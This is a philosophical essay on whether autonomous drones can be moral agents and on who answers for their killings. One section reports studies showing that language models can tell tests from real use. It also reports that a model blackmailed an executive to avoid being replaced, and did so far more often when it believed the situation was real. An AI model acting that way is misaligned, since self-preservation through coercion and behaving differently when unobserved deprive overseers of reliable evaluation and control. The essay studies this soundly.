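Under Floridi and Sanders's conditions, a machine described in a given way either is a moral agent or is not. Other philosophers think moral agency comes in degrees, so that a drone could have more of it than a landmine and less than a soldier. They look at moral capacity, meaning a system's ability to recognise morally relevant facts and be guided by them. An inspector could then ask how much moral capacity a weapon has and whether that is enough for its job.

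### Four kinds of ethical agent

In 2006 the American philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, which Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, explains with everyday examples:

- An ethical impact agent does good or harm, but nobody has built any values into it. A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one.
- An implicit ethical agent has values such as safety built into its construction, like an alarm that warns pilots when the ground is too close. A slot machine designed to keep people gambling is an implicit immoral agent.
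- An explicit ethical agent picks out the morally relevant information in a situation and bases its decision on it, much as a chess program does with the position on the board.
- A full ethical agent also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, the ability to have thoughts about things. So far only humans qualify.

Moor recommended that engineers aim for explicit agents, since nobody knows whether a machine could be a full one. The five test agents fit his scale roughly like this:

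| Agent | Moor's kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Ethical impact | It harms people, and its design takes no account of whom |
| Drone with fixed rules | Implicit or explicit | It contains rules about surrender but can't tell when they fit badly |
| Learning drone | Explicit | It can cite a surrender as a reason and reconsider its choice |
| Soldier without guilt | Full | He is conscious and chooses what to do |
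| Frightened soldier | Full | The same is true of him |

The drone with fixed rules is hard to classify. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* counts a machine as explicit if people can find moral premises in its program, and a rule against shooting people with raised hands is such a premise. Misselhorn, however, requires the machine to recognise morally relevant facts as morally relevant and to respond suitably in varied situations, which this drone can't do.

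The scale also doesn't measure how well anyone behaves. The frightened soldier is at the top, but he may still shoot the man who is surrendering. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* criticizes Moor for never defining a moral agent, and questions whether an autopilot is an agent of any sort. Misselhorn has the same doubt about watches and alarms, because anything good or bad about them comes entirely from their designers and users.

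### Two dimensions

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, pioneers of machine ethics, rate technologies by their autonomy and their sensitivity to ethical considerations. A hammer has neither. A child safety lock has a little sensitivity and no autonomy, while an autopilot has plenty of autonomy and hardly any sensitivity. MedEthEx, a program that teaches medical ethics, is sensitive to ethical considerations but does nothing on its own. Wallach and Allen say a device has operational morality if its designers supplied all of its values, as with the lock, and functional morality if it can itself assess moral challenges and respond to them.

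Because autonomy and ethical sensitivity are separate scales, some machines can't be ranked against each other. The autopilot has more autonomy than MedEthEx but less sensitivity, so neither is simply the more moral of the two. A weapon can also become more dangerous as it becomes more advanced. If a drone gains autonomy but not sensitivity, it will encounter more wounded and surrendering people without being any better at deciding how to treat them.

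Misselhorn (2024), in *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, also grades agents on two dimensions, but uses autonomy and intelligence. She defines autonomy much as the Pentagon does, as operating without outside intervention. She argues that a chess program has enough of both to be an agent because it plays far better than its programmers and they can't predict its moves. It would be inaccurate to say that the programmers chose those moves.

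A moral agent must also act on moral reasons. Like Davidson, Misselhorn explains reasons in terms of beliefs and desires, but she argues that a machine's "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires", which serve the same function without consciousness, are enough for what she calls functional moral agency. This kind of agency includes no compassion or guilt, and so far it covers only narrow kinds of situation.

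Misselhorn adds that a machine is a functional moral agent only as long as people ascribe that status to it. In her view, a chatbot that recognises mental crises and offers help is one, but it would stop being one if humanity died out and it kept running. The last human would still be a moral agent. But a drone's ability to tell a surrendering man from a fighting one doesn't depend on what anybody calls it, and an inspector would want to measure that ability. A high place on the scale doesn't entitle the drone to kill, either. Misselhorn thinks functional moral agents bear no responsibility, and she objects to letting them decide about life and death even in war.

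### Gudmunsen's threshold

*Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023) treats moral agency as a lasting status. A soldier doesn't lose it when his captors tie him up, although he can't act on any moral reason until they release him. Someone can accept this and still think that moral capacity comes in degrees, just as eyesight does even though a driver either passes or fails the eye test.

Gudmunsen argues that a moral agent must be intentional, responsive to moral reasons and autonomous, but need not be conscious. A system is intentional if it has states that work as beliefs and desires do, and he thinks many machines already qualify. A moral agent must also respond to a wide range of moral reasons, and he suggests the range of a typical human as the least controversial standard. It need not be able to state its reasons, since a person who can't speak may still act on moral reasons. It must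 be autonomous because a moral agent has to be capable of responsibility for what it does.

Gudmunsen thinks no existing machine is both autonomous and adequately responsive. A machine can give good moral answers by deferring to its makers' judgement, but then the judgement isn't its own. He proposes letting artificial agents evolve instead of designing them. That would be an alarming way to produce a weapon, because nobody would have chosen the weapon's values.

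The learning drone probably doesn't meet these conditions because it lacks autonomy. The soldier without guilt probably does, even though he spares prisoners for the sake of his career, which isn't a moral reason. Gudmunsen requires only the capacity to respond to moral reasons, and the soldier can have that capacity even if he seldom uses it.

### Leaving consciousness out

Many philosophers would add consciousness to the list. Kenneth Himma argues that nobody can reward or punish a thing that isn't conscious, and that deliberating is something one does consciously. Véliz argues that a being without feelings can't value anything. Gudmunsen replies with an argument about what people can know:

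1. People don't know whether non-humans are conscious.
2. They therefore can't be guided by consciousness when they decide whether a non-human is a moral agent.
3. A condition that can't guide these decisions can't be a condition of moral agency for non-humans.
4. Therefore non-humans don't have to be conscious to be moral agents.

He restricts the argument to non-humans because people have good grounds for thinking that other humans are conscious, such as their similarity to oneself.

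The third premise is the weak one. Critics object that water is H₂O even if nobody can test for it. Gudmunsen answers with an imaginary planet where half the water-like liquid has a different chemical formula and nobody can ever detect the difference. The inhabitants' word "water" surely refers to both liquids, so he concludes that a concept can't depend on something its users can't detect.

But people on that planet have never picked out H₂O by itself, whereas everyone knows from experience what being conscious is like. We may never be able to find out whether a fish has a headache, but hurting is still part of what a headache is. Gudmunsen's best response is that being conscious doesn't show anyone that consciousness is what makes them a moral agent. That is true, but both sides still need to explain what consciousness contributes.

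Semler takes up that task in *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), an Oxford thesis that Véliz co-supervised, and reaches the opposite conclusion. She goes through the abilities a moral agent needs and argues that each can exist without consciousness. Someone may want a marker pen to write on a whiteboard without feeling any craving for it. A person can know what sandpaper is without having touched any, and can learn from a message that a stranger is in pain. Semler accepts that humans usually feel the pull of moral reasons, but denies that a feeling must be necessary for a decision just because it usually accompanies one.

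This is more persuasive than the argument about knowledge, but it doesn't fully answer Véliz. Even if any particular desire can occur without a feeling, a being that has never felt anything might be unable to have desires. Semler and Gudmunsen also disagree about what present machines lack. Gudmunsen thinks many of them have beliefs and desires but lack autonomy, while Semler denies that they have any mental states.

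### Would the drone have held its fire?

Semler divides responsiveness to moral reasons into three abilities. An agent has to notice the morally relevant features of a situation, treat them as reasons for or against an action, and change its decision when the reasons change. The third ability is counterfactual because it concerns what the agent would have done if the facts had been different.

Suppose the drone kills the man who is dropping shells into the mortar. If it was responding to moral reasons, it would have held its fire had he raised his hands, and done so because he was surrendering. A single comparison can't establish that surrender would have been the reason, because several things change when a man raises his hands. One drone might hold its fire when it sees raised hands, another when it sees no weapon or ammunition on a man, and a third when it recognises a surrender.

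| What the man does | Raised-hands drone | No-weapon drone | Surrender drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops a shell into the tube | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Stands with empty hands raised | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Lifts a shell over his head to load it | Holds | Fires | Fires |
| Kneels waving a white shirt, rifle on his back | Fires | Fires | Holds |
| Rests empty-handed between shells | Fires | Holds | Fires |

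An ordinary trial would probably contain the first two scenes, in which all three drones behave alike. Only the other scenes distinguish them. Even five right answers wouldn't prove that a drone recognises surrender, because it could be following another cue that nobody has thought to vary. But each new kind of scene rules out some of the alternatives.

The tests also have to examine the drone's decisions, not just the results, because a drone with a jammed release mechanism would have killed nobody in any of the five scenes, however badly it decided.

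Semler doubts that language models treat moral considerations as reasons at all. She argues that a model refuses to produce a racist stereotype because human raters gave such answers low marks during training. She compares it to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

The comparison may confuse how a system acquired a habit with what the habit now responds to. A recruit might first spare prisoners because his sergeant shouts at him, and years later do it for the prisoners' sake. Semler answers that children learn to reflect on moral principles, and she sees no sign that this kind of training gives machines the same ability. Engineers could investigate part of this by separating approval from the moral reason. They could tell the drone that its operators will rate it highly for killing the man with raised hands, then see whether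 it still holds its fire.

### The moral Turing test

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed judging whether a machine can think by its written conversation. The machine passes if a questioner can't tell its answers from a person's. In 2000 Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a moral Turing test, in which the conversation is about morality. Because a machine might fail by giving better answers than people do, they also considered a comparative version. Judges see what a human and a machine did, without knowing which is which, and say which behaved less morally. The machine passes if the judges don't choose it more often than they choose the human.

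Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued in 2016 that a test based on imitation is open to deception and may reward inferior conduct. An engineer who wanted to make a drone indistinguishable from a typical person would have to give it typical prejudices. The soldier without guilt could pass easily because he can predict what other people will condemn, but his answers wouldn't show what he would do if nobody was watching. Arnold and Scheutz wanted designers to build systems whose reasoning others can inspect and verify.

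Language models have since done well with human judges. In 2024 the psychologist Eyal Aharoni, who had led the forced-choice study of psychopathic offenders, published a modified moral Turing test with several colleagues. They showed 299 American adults written explanations of why various acts were wrong, some by people and some by OpenAI's GPT-4. Without knowing the source, the participants rated the model's explanations higher on almost every measure, including virtue and trustworthiness. The researchers then asked which explanations were the machine's, and the participants did better than chance. GPT-4 therefore did well in the comparative version of the test but failed the original one, possibly because its explanations were noticeably better than the people's.

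In 2025 Danica Dillion and her colleagues reported a similar result from a harder test. Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than the advice in "The Ethicist", a professional philosopher's column in the *New York Times*.

These experiments measured how much people liked the writing. Semler points out that a model trained on many examples of moral reasoning ought to produce convincing moral reasoning, especially when asked directly for a moral judgement. Its explanation may also have played no part in how it reached the verdict. She has the same worry about a 2023 study in which GPT-4 took the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire about which considerations matter most in a dilemma. GPT-4 scored at about the level of graduate students, but the theory behind the test is so widely discussed that the model's training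 data probably included many of those discussions.

### Competence and performance

Researchers have since tried to test what Haas and colleagues call moral competence, which requires the right reasons as well as acceptable answers. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Daniel Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five abilities: identifying the relevant features of a case, weighing them, linking them to moral reasons, reaching a coherent judgement, and noticing when important information is missing. They compared six leading language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers.

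In the first experiment, which used standard short dilemmas, the models generally did better than ordinary people. For the second, the researchers wrote new cases that buried the morally relevant details among irrelevant ones, and several of the models did significantly worse than people. The standard dilemmas were easier because their writers had already removed almost everything irrelevant.

That is a problem in the riverbed case, where nobody has sorted the details in advance. The drone's camera records stones, shadows, a dog, the colour of a shirt and a can. Detecting that it can't identify what is in the can may be the most important thing the drone does. The models in the experiment date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may perform much better, but a test of the old kind wouldn't show it.

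Competence also includes knowing when not to change one's mind. Semler cites a 2023 experiment in which language models often gave up correct answers after a user raised invalid objections. An enemy could persuade a drone with this weakness to stop protecting prisoners. This evidence is also old, and Semler's other examples of poor reasoning, such as failures at long multiplication, are weak evidence about current systems.

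### From the examination to the battlefield

In a classroom, the frightened soldier could probably write an excellent answer about the man with raised hands, because he has had the lectures and has time to think. Under mortar fire, he may shoot before he remembers any of it. A drone doesn't panic, but it could also do worse in battle than on a written test, because it has to get the facts through a dusty lens and may have to run a smaller model than the one tested.

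Realistic trials would help, and engineers can calculate how many they need. If a drone makes a fatal mistake with probability *p* in each encounter, and the encounters are independent, its chance of completing *n* encounters without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.001 and *n* = 3,000, this is about 0.05. A clean record over 3,000 varied trials is therefore fairly good evidence that the drone makes a fatal mistake less than once in 1,000 encounters, but only in encounters like the trials. For example, 3,000 tests on the same sunny range would show very little about how the drone would perform over a riverbed at dusk.

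The calculation also assumes that the drone behaves the same way in trials and in war, which is doubtful if it can tell them apart. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues tested whether language models can distinguish tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. Given a random example of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people.

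Recognising a test seems to affect what models do. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 handled email for a fictional company and discovered that the executive who planned to replace it was having an affair. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. Because the runs were grouped by what the model stated, the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the gap is large enough to worry anyone who certifies weapons.

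A drone could behave differently in trials without intending to deceive anyone. If every target in its trials was a dummy without body heat, it might learn to treat dummies one way and people another. Testers could make trials harder to recognise by mixing staged scenes into ordinary patrols, with the drone's warhead removed. They would also have to discount a perfect score if the drone could have told staged scenes from real ones.

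### Better than the average soldier

Some philosophers think it unreasonable to demand perfect conduct of weapons, because no army demands it of its soldiers before sending them to war. In Dakota Digital Academy's *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, Don Howard endorses Arkin's comparative standard, which requires only that an autonomous weapon perform better than the average human soldier. Howard's example is the American air attack of October 2015 on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. He argues that a drone of Arkin's design would not have fired, because it would have had the coordinates of protected buildings. However, the American military's inquiry found that the aircraft had taken off without its list of protected sites, and Arkin's drone would also have depended on somebody loading that list.

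Howard doesn't think written rules are enough for every battlefield. He wants weapons to acquire habits of moral response from experience, somewhat as children do. Arkin objects that nobody could predict what such a machine would do or get a proper justification from it, and Misselhorn would confine this kind of learning to the laboratory. Howard replies that soldiers are unpredictable too, and that their justifications are rationalisations after the fact. He may be right about that, but armies have centuries of experience with how soldiers go wrong and very little with how a learning weapon would.

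Howard thinks the capacity a weapon needs depends on its task. Britain's Brimstone missile, which can find its own targets within a set area, has to tell tanks from passenger cars. A robot guarding a checkpoint would have to make much finer distinctions. He proposes that states agree on detailed requirements for each kind of weapon and show in realistic trials that the weapon meets them, without revealing its software. He would build this on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which already obliges states to review whether a new weapon would be lawful. He accepts that each state would have to certify its own weapons, which would tempt governments to choose easy trials.

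### What American troops said in 2006

Arkin bases his low opinion of soldiers' conduct mainly on an American military survey from the Iraq war, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). Army medical experts questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines between 28 August and 3 October 2006, according to *U.S. Marines unlikely to report civilian abuse* (2007), a news report on the findings. About 10% admitted mistreating civilians, by violence or by damaging their property unnecessarily. Troops with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or symptoms of mental illness were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

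The troops' attitudes were just as worrying. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, according to the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. More than a third thought torture should be allowed to save a comrade's life. Fewer than half would report a team member for unethical behaviour.

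The 10% figure combines beating a civilian with breaking his furniture, so it isn't a rate of war crimes, though Howard calls the number of war crimes that troops admitted staggering. Some troops may have kept quiet, so the true figure for mistreatment could be higher. Someone who doesn't agree that every civilian deserves respect may still never harm one. The survey was the first in its series to ask about battlefield ethics, as the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* noted, so there were no earlier answers for comparison.

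The survey counted people, not decisions, which is the biggest problem with comparing its results to a machine's. Suppose 100 soldiers each deal with civilians 200 times, and ten of them mistreat a civilian once each. Ten per cent of the soldiers have done wrong, but in only 10 of 20,000 encounters, or 0.05%. A drone that mistreated civilians in 1% of its encounters would have a rate twenty times higher, even though 1% looks better than 10%.

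The survey also doesn't show that machines are the remedy. The Department of Defense's report to Congress on the survey, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings* (2008), covered ways to improve training in battlefield ethics. If training or shorter tours improved soldiers' conduct, a weapon would have to outperform the improved soldiers.

### Average conduct and the person at risk

Erich Riesen sets a different standard on the Blog of the APA. He wants an autonomous weapon to follow the laws of war as well as weapons whose targets people choose, such as remotely piloted drones, do on average. He argues that it doesn't have to do better, because it already spares soldiers danger, trauma and guilt. He adds that armies could require it to be more certain of its target before it fires, since losing a machine isn't a moral loss in itself.

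Whether an autonomous weapon would behave better than a human depends on which human it is compared with. Arkin's case rests partly on the fear and exhaustion of soldiers in combat, but a drone pilot in Nevada is in no physical danger. Howard himself notes that such pilots often watch their targets for hours and get to know their families. An autonomous drone might therefore behave better than a frightened soldier but worse than the pilot it would replace.

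More civilians can also die even when the rate of mistakes falls. If pilots carry out 1,000 attacks and wrongly kill a civilian in 2% of them, 20 civilians die. If autonomous drones halve the rate but are so cheap and safe to use that the army attacks 3,000 times, 30 die. Riesen considers the related worry that safer weapons make governments readier to go to war. He replies that this worry applies to every technology that protects soldiers, and that the size of the effect is an empirical question. That seems right, but an army would then have to estimate the effect before claiming that the drones save lives.

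An autonomous drone could pass all these comparisons and still have no moral capacity. A fence around a minefield also saves lives, but it doesn't recognise what a life is worth. Riesen would agree, since he holds that these weapons aren't moral agents and can malfunction but can't commit war crimes. He sees them as extensions of human agency, and thinks tests should check whether they reliably carry out judgements that people made beforehand about surrender and acceptable harm.

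Defenders of the comparative standard can say that this is all the boy in the riverbed needs. He is better off with a drone that spares him, even if it has no moral capacity, than with a soldier who has that capacity but panics and shoots him. That argument is hard to reject as long as the question is whether to send a soldier or a drone.

But the boy cares about how the drone treats him, not about its average. Suppose soldiers in his valley would wrongly kill 20 civilians in a year, two of them children carrying water, while drones would wrongly kill only ten, but eight of them would be children carrying water, because the drones mistake the cans for ammunition. Using drones would halve the number of wrongful deaths but make the boy four times as likely to be killed. A drone that could detect its own uncertainty about what was in a can, and wait for more information, might avoid most of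 those eight deaths.

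## Morality as accountability and respect between persons

If a drone killed the boy in the riverbed, his mother would hardly be satisfied to learn that drones kill fewer children than soldiers do. She might want to know who decided that he should die, what that person's reasons were, and whether that person would repeat them to her face. Several philosophers think morality is about such claims between people. If they are right, a moral agent must be able to stand in certain relations to others, and an inspector who tests a drone on its own may not find out whether it can.

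### The claims people have on one another

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that whether an act is wrong depends on whether it can be justified to others. Roughly, an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any set of principles that permitted it, assuming that everyone was looking for principles that all could accept. Consider a principle that lets drones kill people who have surrendered. Someone who has surrendered could object that he would be killed when he no longer threatens anyone. An army could answer that prisoners are expensive to guard, but that complaint is much weaker than his, so he can reasonably reject the principle.

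Scanlon had in mind an unforced agreement, which matters for weapons. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, imagines civilians who would rather face autonomous weapons than heavily armed, badly trained nineteen-year-olds. He accepts that this preference may be rational but thinks it doesn't justify sending the weapons, because the attacker is in effect threatening to send the nineteen-year-olds otherwise.

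Engineers could build a drone that followed principles nobody could reasonably reject, so a machine could meet Scanlon's standard for moral conformity. To be a moral agent, it would also have to work out what others could object to and treat a good objection as a reason not to act. The learning drone does something like this when it revises a choice. Scanlon thought people have reason to care about justifying themselves to others because doing so lets them live together on terms of mutual recognition. It isn't obvious that a drone has any such relationship to preserve.

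Stephen Darwall, another American philosopher, put accountability at the centre of morality in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). Like Véliz, he uses the example of someone standing on your foot. You could tell the person that you are in pain, which would give anybody a reason to help, or you could demand that they move because they have no right to stand there. The demand assumes that you have the authority to make it and that the person can accept it and hold themselves to it. For Darwall, moral obligations are what people have the authority to demand of one another in this way.

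A drone would therefore have to do more than predict and avoid complaints, which the soldier without guilt does very well. It would have to recognise that the man with raised hands is entitled to its restraint, and blame itself if it failed him. Darwall also thinks that accountability is mutual, so a drone that people could hold to account might in turn demand an explanation from the officer who sent it into enemy fire.

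The British philosopher P. F. Strawson started from people's feelings about one another in his 1962 lecture "Freedom and Resentment". If someone treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if they did it out of contempt, but you will resent it only if they showed contempt. Strawson called feelings such as resentment, gratitude and guilt "reactive attitudes", meaning reactions to the good or ill will that people show. You drop your resentment if the person has an excuse, such as not having seen your hand. You may also drop it because the person is a small child or severely deranged, in which case you take an "objective attitude" and try to manage, treat or train them.

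Armies take the objective attitude to drones. After a bad strike, they ground the fleet and look for the fault. Resenting a drone would make sense only if its conduct could show regard or disregard for people. A drone that killed prisoners because guarding them was too much trouble would come close to showing disregard, since it would have registered their interest in living and given it almost no weight. Whether that is ill will depends on whether a functional state can be a real attitude, which is the same dispute as before.

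Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, goes further in a discussion of language models. He argues that accountability is a position in a human practice, rather than an ability. Others can challenge what the holder of this position does, impose sanctions and withdraw their trust. On his account, no test of a model's behaviour could show that it occupies this position, however capable it became, though he leaves open whether future institutions could give it one. The argument has some force, because nobody could discover that a woman is a judge by examining her brain. But most positions, including a judge's, also require abilities.

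### A massacre with nobody to blame

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, built an influential argument on the idea that someone must answer for deaths in war. In his example, the autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of surrendered soldiers, he stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion about its orders. The aircraft knew what it was doing. A human pilot who did the same would face a charge of war crimes, so Sparrow asks whom we should charge. His argument works by elimination:

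1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly bear responsibility for what a truly autonomous weapon does.
3. Neither can the commanding officer.
4. Neither can the machine, because nobody could punish it.
5. There are no other plausible candidates.
6. Therefore it is wrong to fight with truly autonomous weapons.

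Skerker, Purves and Jenkins state the fifth step explicitly in their summary in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*. Sparrow means more by "truly autonomous" than the Pentagon does. He means a weapon that acts on its own beliefs, desires and values and revises them as it learns, so that its orders influence what it does but don't determine it.

Sparrow defends the first step mainly as a matter of respect. He thinks the least we owe our enemies is for someone to accept responsibility for killing them, and that if nobody does, we treat them like vermin. Their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why they were killed. Responsibility also matters in practice, because courts can't enforce the laws of war if they have nobody to prosecute. Sparrow accepts that a death in war is occasionally nobody's fault, but he objects to weapons that make this normal,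 and he thinks landmines are wrong partly for this reason.

Jenkins and Purves replied that the argument loses its force if the weapon never makes a mistake, because it would be mysterious if the lack of anyone to blame for a war crime mattered when the weapon never committed one. Sparrow can answer that he was also talking about lawful deaths, and that someone should take responsibility for the decision to kill the man firing the mortar. That seems right, but the commander is an obvious candidate, because the drone did what she sent it to do. A good weapon would therefore mostly cause the deaths for which this requirement is easiest to meet, and would seldom commit the atrocities for which it is hardest.

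### The programmer and the commander

Sparrow gives two reasons for not blaming the programmers. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it takes on the risk. And if the weapon learns from experience, it may make choices the programmers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow thinks blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

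But a manufacturer, unlike a parent, sells what it produces to armies. If it can't predict whom its weapon will kill, it has a reason not to sell the weapon, and selling it anyway may itself be negligent. A warning doesn't remove all of the blame, just as a label reading "brakes may fail" wouldn't excuse a carmaker.

The commander has a similar defence. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and she answers for the results. Sparrow thinks this is fair for artillery and for the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, she would be answering for choices that were not hers. An army could require a human to approve each attack, but Sparrow expects this to be temporary, because combat keeps getting faster and an enemy can jam the radio link. Even a pilot who makes the final decision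 may rely on an AI system to tell him which aircraft are hostile.

Sparrow assumes that nobody else can be responsible for what an agent does autonomously, but people don't generally believe this. If a prison governor puts a violent inmate in charge of a dormitory, the inmate is to blame for the beatings that follow, and the governor for giving him the job. Similarly, a commander who knew or should have known that a drone might bomb prisoners is responsible for taking that risk. If nobody could have known, she may be blameless, but the deaths then look more like the accidents that Sparrow accepts as part of war.

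Sparrow compares the weapons to child soldiers. Children are autonomous enough that their commanders don't fully control them, but too immature to be responsible for what they do. When an army of children fights, he writes, "no one is in control". He expects advanced weapons to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future.

The comparison is good, but it also helps his opponents. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of recruiting children and using them to fight. He was charged for what he did to the children, not for any killings they committed. So people do hold an adult responsible for sending someone who should never have been sent, even if responsibility for each killing remains unclear.

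That leaves a narrower gap than the one Sparrow described, containing only the deaths that a weapon causes deliberately, for its own reasons, after everyone involved has taken proper care. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who replied to Sparrow in 2016, would treat these deaths like the failure of a well-built bridge. If engineers reasonably designed the bridge for the worst rain in 500 years and it collapses in the worst rain in 1,000, nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller would allow autonomous weapons that endanger non-combatants less than an all-human army does, provided the risk is as low as technology can make it.

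The philosopher Zac Cogley objects, in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, that the same reasoning would excuse soldiers. If better training made a battalion safer for civilians than any before it, and one of its members then murdered a prisoner, people would still ask whether he was to blame. The objection shows that the comparison with a bridge fails if the weapon is a moral agent, but it gives no reason to reject the comparison if the weapon is only a device.

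### Sharing the responsibility

Sparrow considers the candidates for responsibility one at a time. Seumas Miller (2025) thinks they may be responsible together. He describes a drone strike on a man who is burying a roadside bomb. A soldier on the ground reports him, analysts study the video, a commander gives the order and an operator fires. Miller calls this a joint action because each does his part to achieve a shared end. Each is responsible for his own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the man's death, but there is no separate group mind to blame.

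Miller uses this account to argue that autonomous weapons need not leave a gap in moral responsibility. If politicians and commanders knew or should have known that a weapon was unpredictable, and deployed it anyway, they are responsible for the unjust deaths that result. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

The crew were trying to kill the bomb-layer. Nobody who built or launched Sparrow's aircraft was trying to kill prisoners, so the massacre isn't their joint action in the same sense. Their responsibility has to come from the risk they took. This explains responsibility in many real cases, since armies and manufacturers usually know a good deal about how their weapons fail, but not when everyone was careful and the weapon did something nobody could have expected.

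Miller's second proposal for such cases is to design the jobs differently. An institution can create a responsibility that nobody had before by attaching it to a role, and whoever takes the job then has that responsibility. An army might require a named officer to approve each drone for each mission and answer for whatever it does.

Sparrow would say that this risks punishing an officer for something she couldn't control, and he would be right if the army sent her to prison for murder. But accountability can be milder than that. Navies have relieved captains who were asleep when their ships ran aground, and captains take command knowing this. An army could likewise require the officer to explain the launch in public, take part in compensating the family and perhaps give up her command. The boy's mother might still not learn why the drone killed her son, but she would learn who sent it and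 what risks that person had accepted, which is a large part of what Sparrow thinks families deserve.

Miller also wants to prohibit weapons that nobody can override once they are running, and he finds it hard to see why anyone would design one. The obvious reason is that jamming can cut operators off from a weapon. The drone in the riverbed has lost contact with its operators, so an override would be useless when they most needed it.

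### Can anyone punish a robot?

The machine is the last candidate for responsibility. Sparrow considers whether an army could punish an intelligent weapon by docking its wages (if it had any), locking it up, giving it electric shocks or destroying it. But he thinks punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that matters to us, so that if we later found out the machine was innocent, we would have to feel we had seriously wronged it and owed it something. A machine that could suffer like that would be a moral person, and the army would gain nothing by risking it instead of a soldier, as Madock also argues.

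Cogley thinks punishing robots makes more sense than this suggests. He wants robots to learn from people's criticism through a functional state called "machine guilt", in which the robot represents what it did as wrong and how serious the wrong was, and changes how it judges such acts in future. Machine guilt would alter the robot's choices, whereas Arkin's adaptor only switches off weapons. Cogley would leave out the mechanisms that produce pain, so that the robot would not be a moral patient.

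He argues that such a robot could deserve blame within the field it was built for. Blame is partly meant to tell a wrongdoer that he has done wrong and to get him to acknowledge it. The robot could take in the message, reply that it was changing its judgement, and then change it.

Punishment is harder to apply to robots, because Cogley accepts that punishment must harm the offender. He therefore writes the word with an asterisk when he means disabling or destroying a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. He thinks this could achieve what people want from ordinary punishment, including deterrence, restored trust and moral education. If people hurt human offenders only because the pain is needed for these results, a robot that could improve without pain would be an advantage. If they just want the offender to hurt, Cogley thinks the desire is sadistic and deserves no weight.

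A person can want retribution without enjoying the offender's loss. She may want a murderer to lose his freedom because she thinks that he took a life and should not go on with his own as if nothing had happened. A drone that has no life to go on with can't be punished in this way.

It's also unclear what effect condemnation would have on the robot. If engineers could correct its judgement by training it on new examples, they wouldn't need to condemn it first. The message might be meant for people instead, but the boy's mother might feel insulted if the army held a ceremony to destroy a drone it could replace within days.

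Still, an agent may be responsible even if nobody can punish it. Cogley discusses an example from Stephen Kershnar, in which a woman who is about to die uses violence to defend other people. If she wrongs someone, nobody will be able to punish her, yet she may deserve blame. Sparrow could reply that we can imagine punishing her if she had lived, but we can't imagine punishing a machine that feels nothing. Cogley has shown how a machine might respond to blame, but a family that wants someone to answer for a death may reasonably want more than for the machine to improve.

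### Do people blame robots?

Psychologists have asked whether ordinary people judge robots by moral standards at all. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle gave 199 people online a story about a coal mine. A train with failed brakes is about to crash into a wall and kill four miners. Either a repairman or an advanced repair robot, depending on the version, can switch the train onto a side rail, where it will hit and kill one miner. The collision will slow the train and save the four. In half of the stories the repairman or robot diverts the train, and in the other half he or it does nothing.

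The participants said whether the decision was morally wrong and rated from 0 to 100 how much blame the agent deserved. They then judged the other kind of agent in the same situation. Malle, Scheutz and others had run a similar experiment in 2015, but its story made it easier to see the single miner's death as a side effect. In the new story, hitting him was clearly the means of saving the others.

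| Experiment and agent | Wrong to divert | Wrong to do nothing | Blame for diverting | Blame for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, human | 49% | 15% | 60 | 12 |
| 2015, robot | 13% | 30% | 40 | 29 |
| New story, human and robot combined | 36% | 16% | 41.6 | 21.5 |

In 2015 people had seemed to want the robot to sacrifice one miner to save four, but the human to leave the switch alone. With the new story, this difference disappeared from participants' first judgements. They thought diverting the train was worse than doing nothing, whether the robot or the human did it. The order of the questions also mattered. Only 14% of those who judged the human first thought he was wrong to do nothing, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a robot that did nothing. Scheutz and Malle suggest that thinking about the robot may have made people expect more of the human.

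The robot in the story repairs mines and has no weapon, so the results may not apply to a machine that armies build to kill. The new story also emphasized saving lives more, which could explain some of the change. If a few sentences can remove the difference in how people judge humans and robots, people probably don't have settled standards for robots yet.

The answers also do not show what people think a robot is. Participants had to choose between "morally wrong" and "not morally wrong". Someone who believes that a robot, like a lift, cannot do wrong would have to choose "not morally wrong", as would someone who thinks the robot made an admirable decision.

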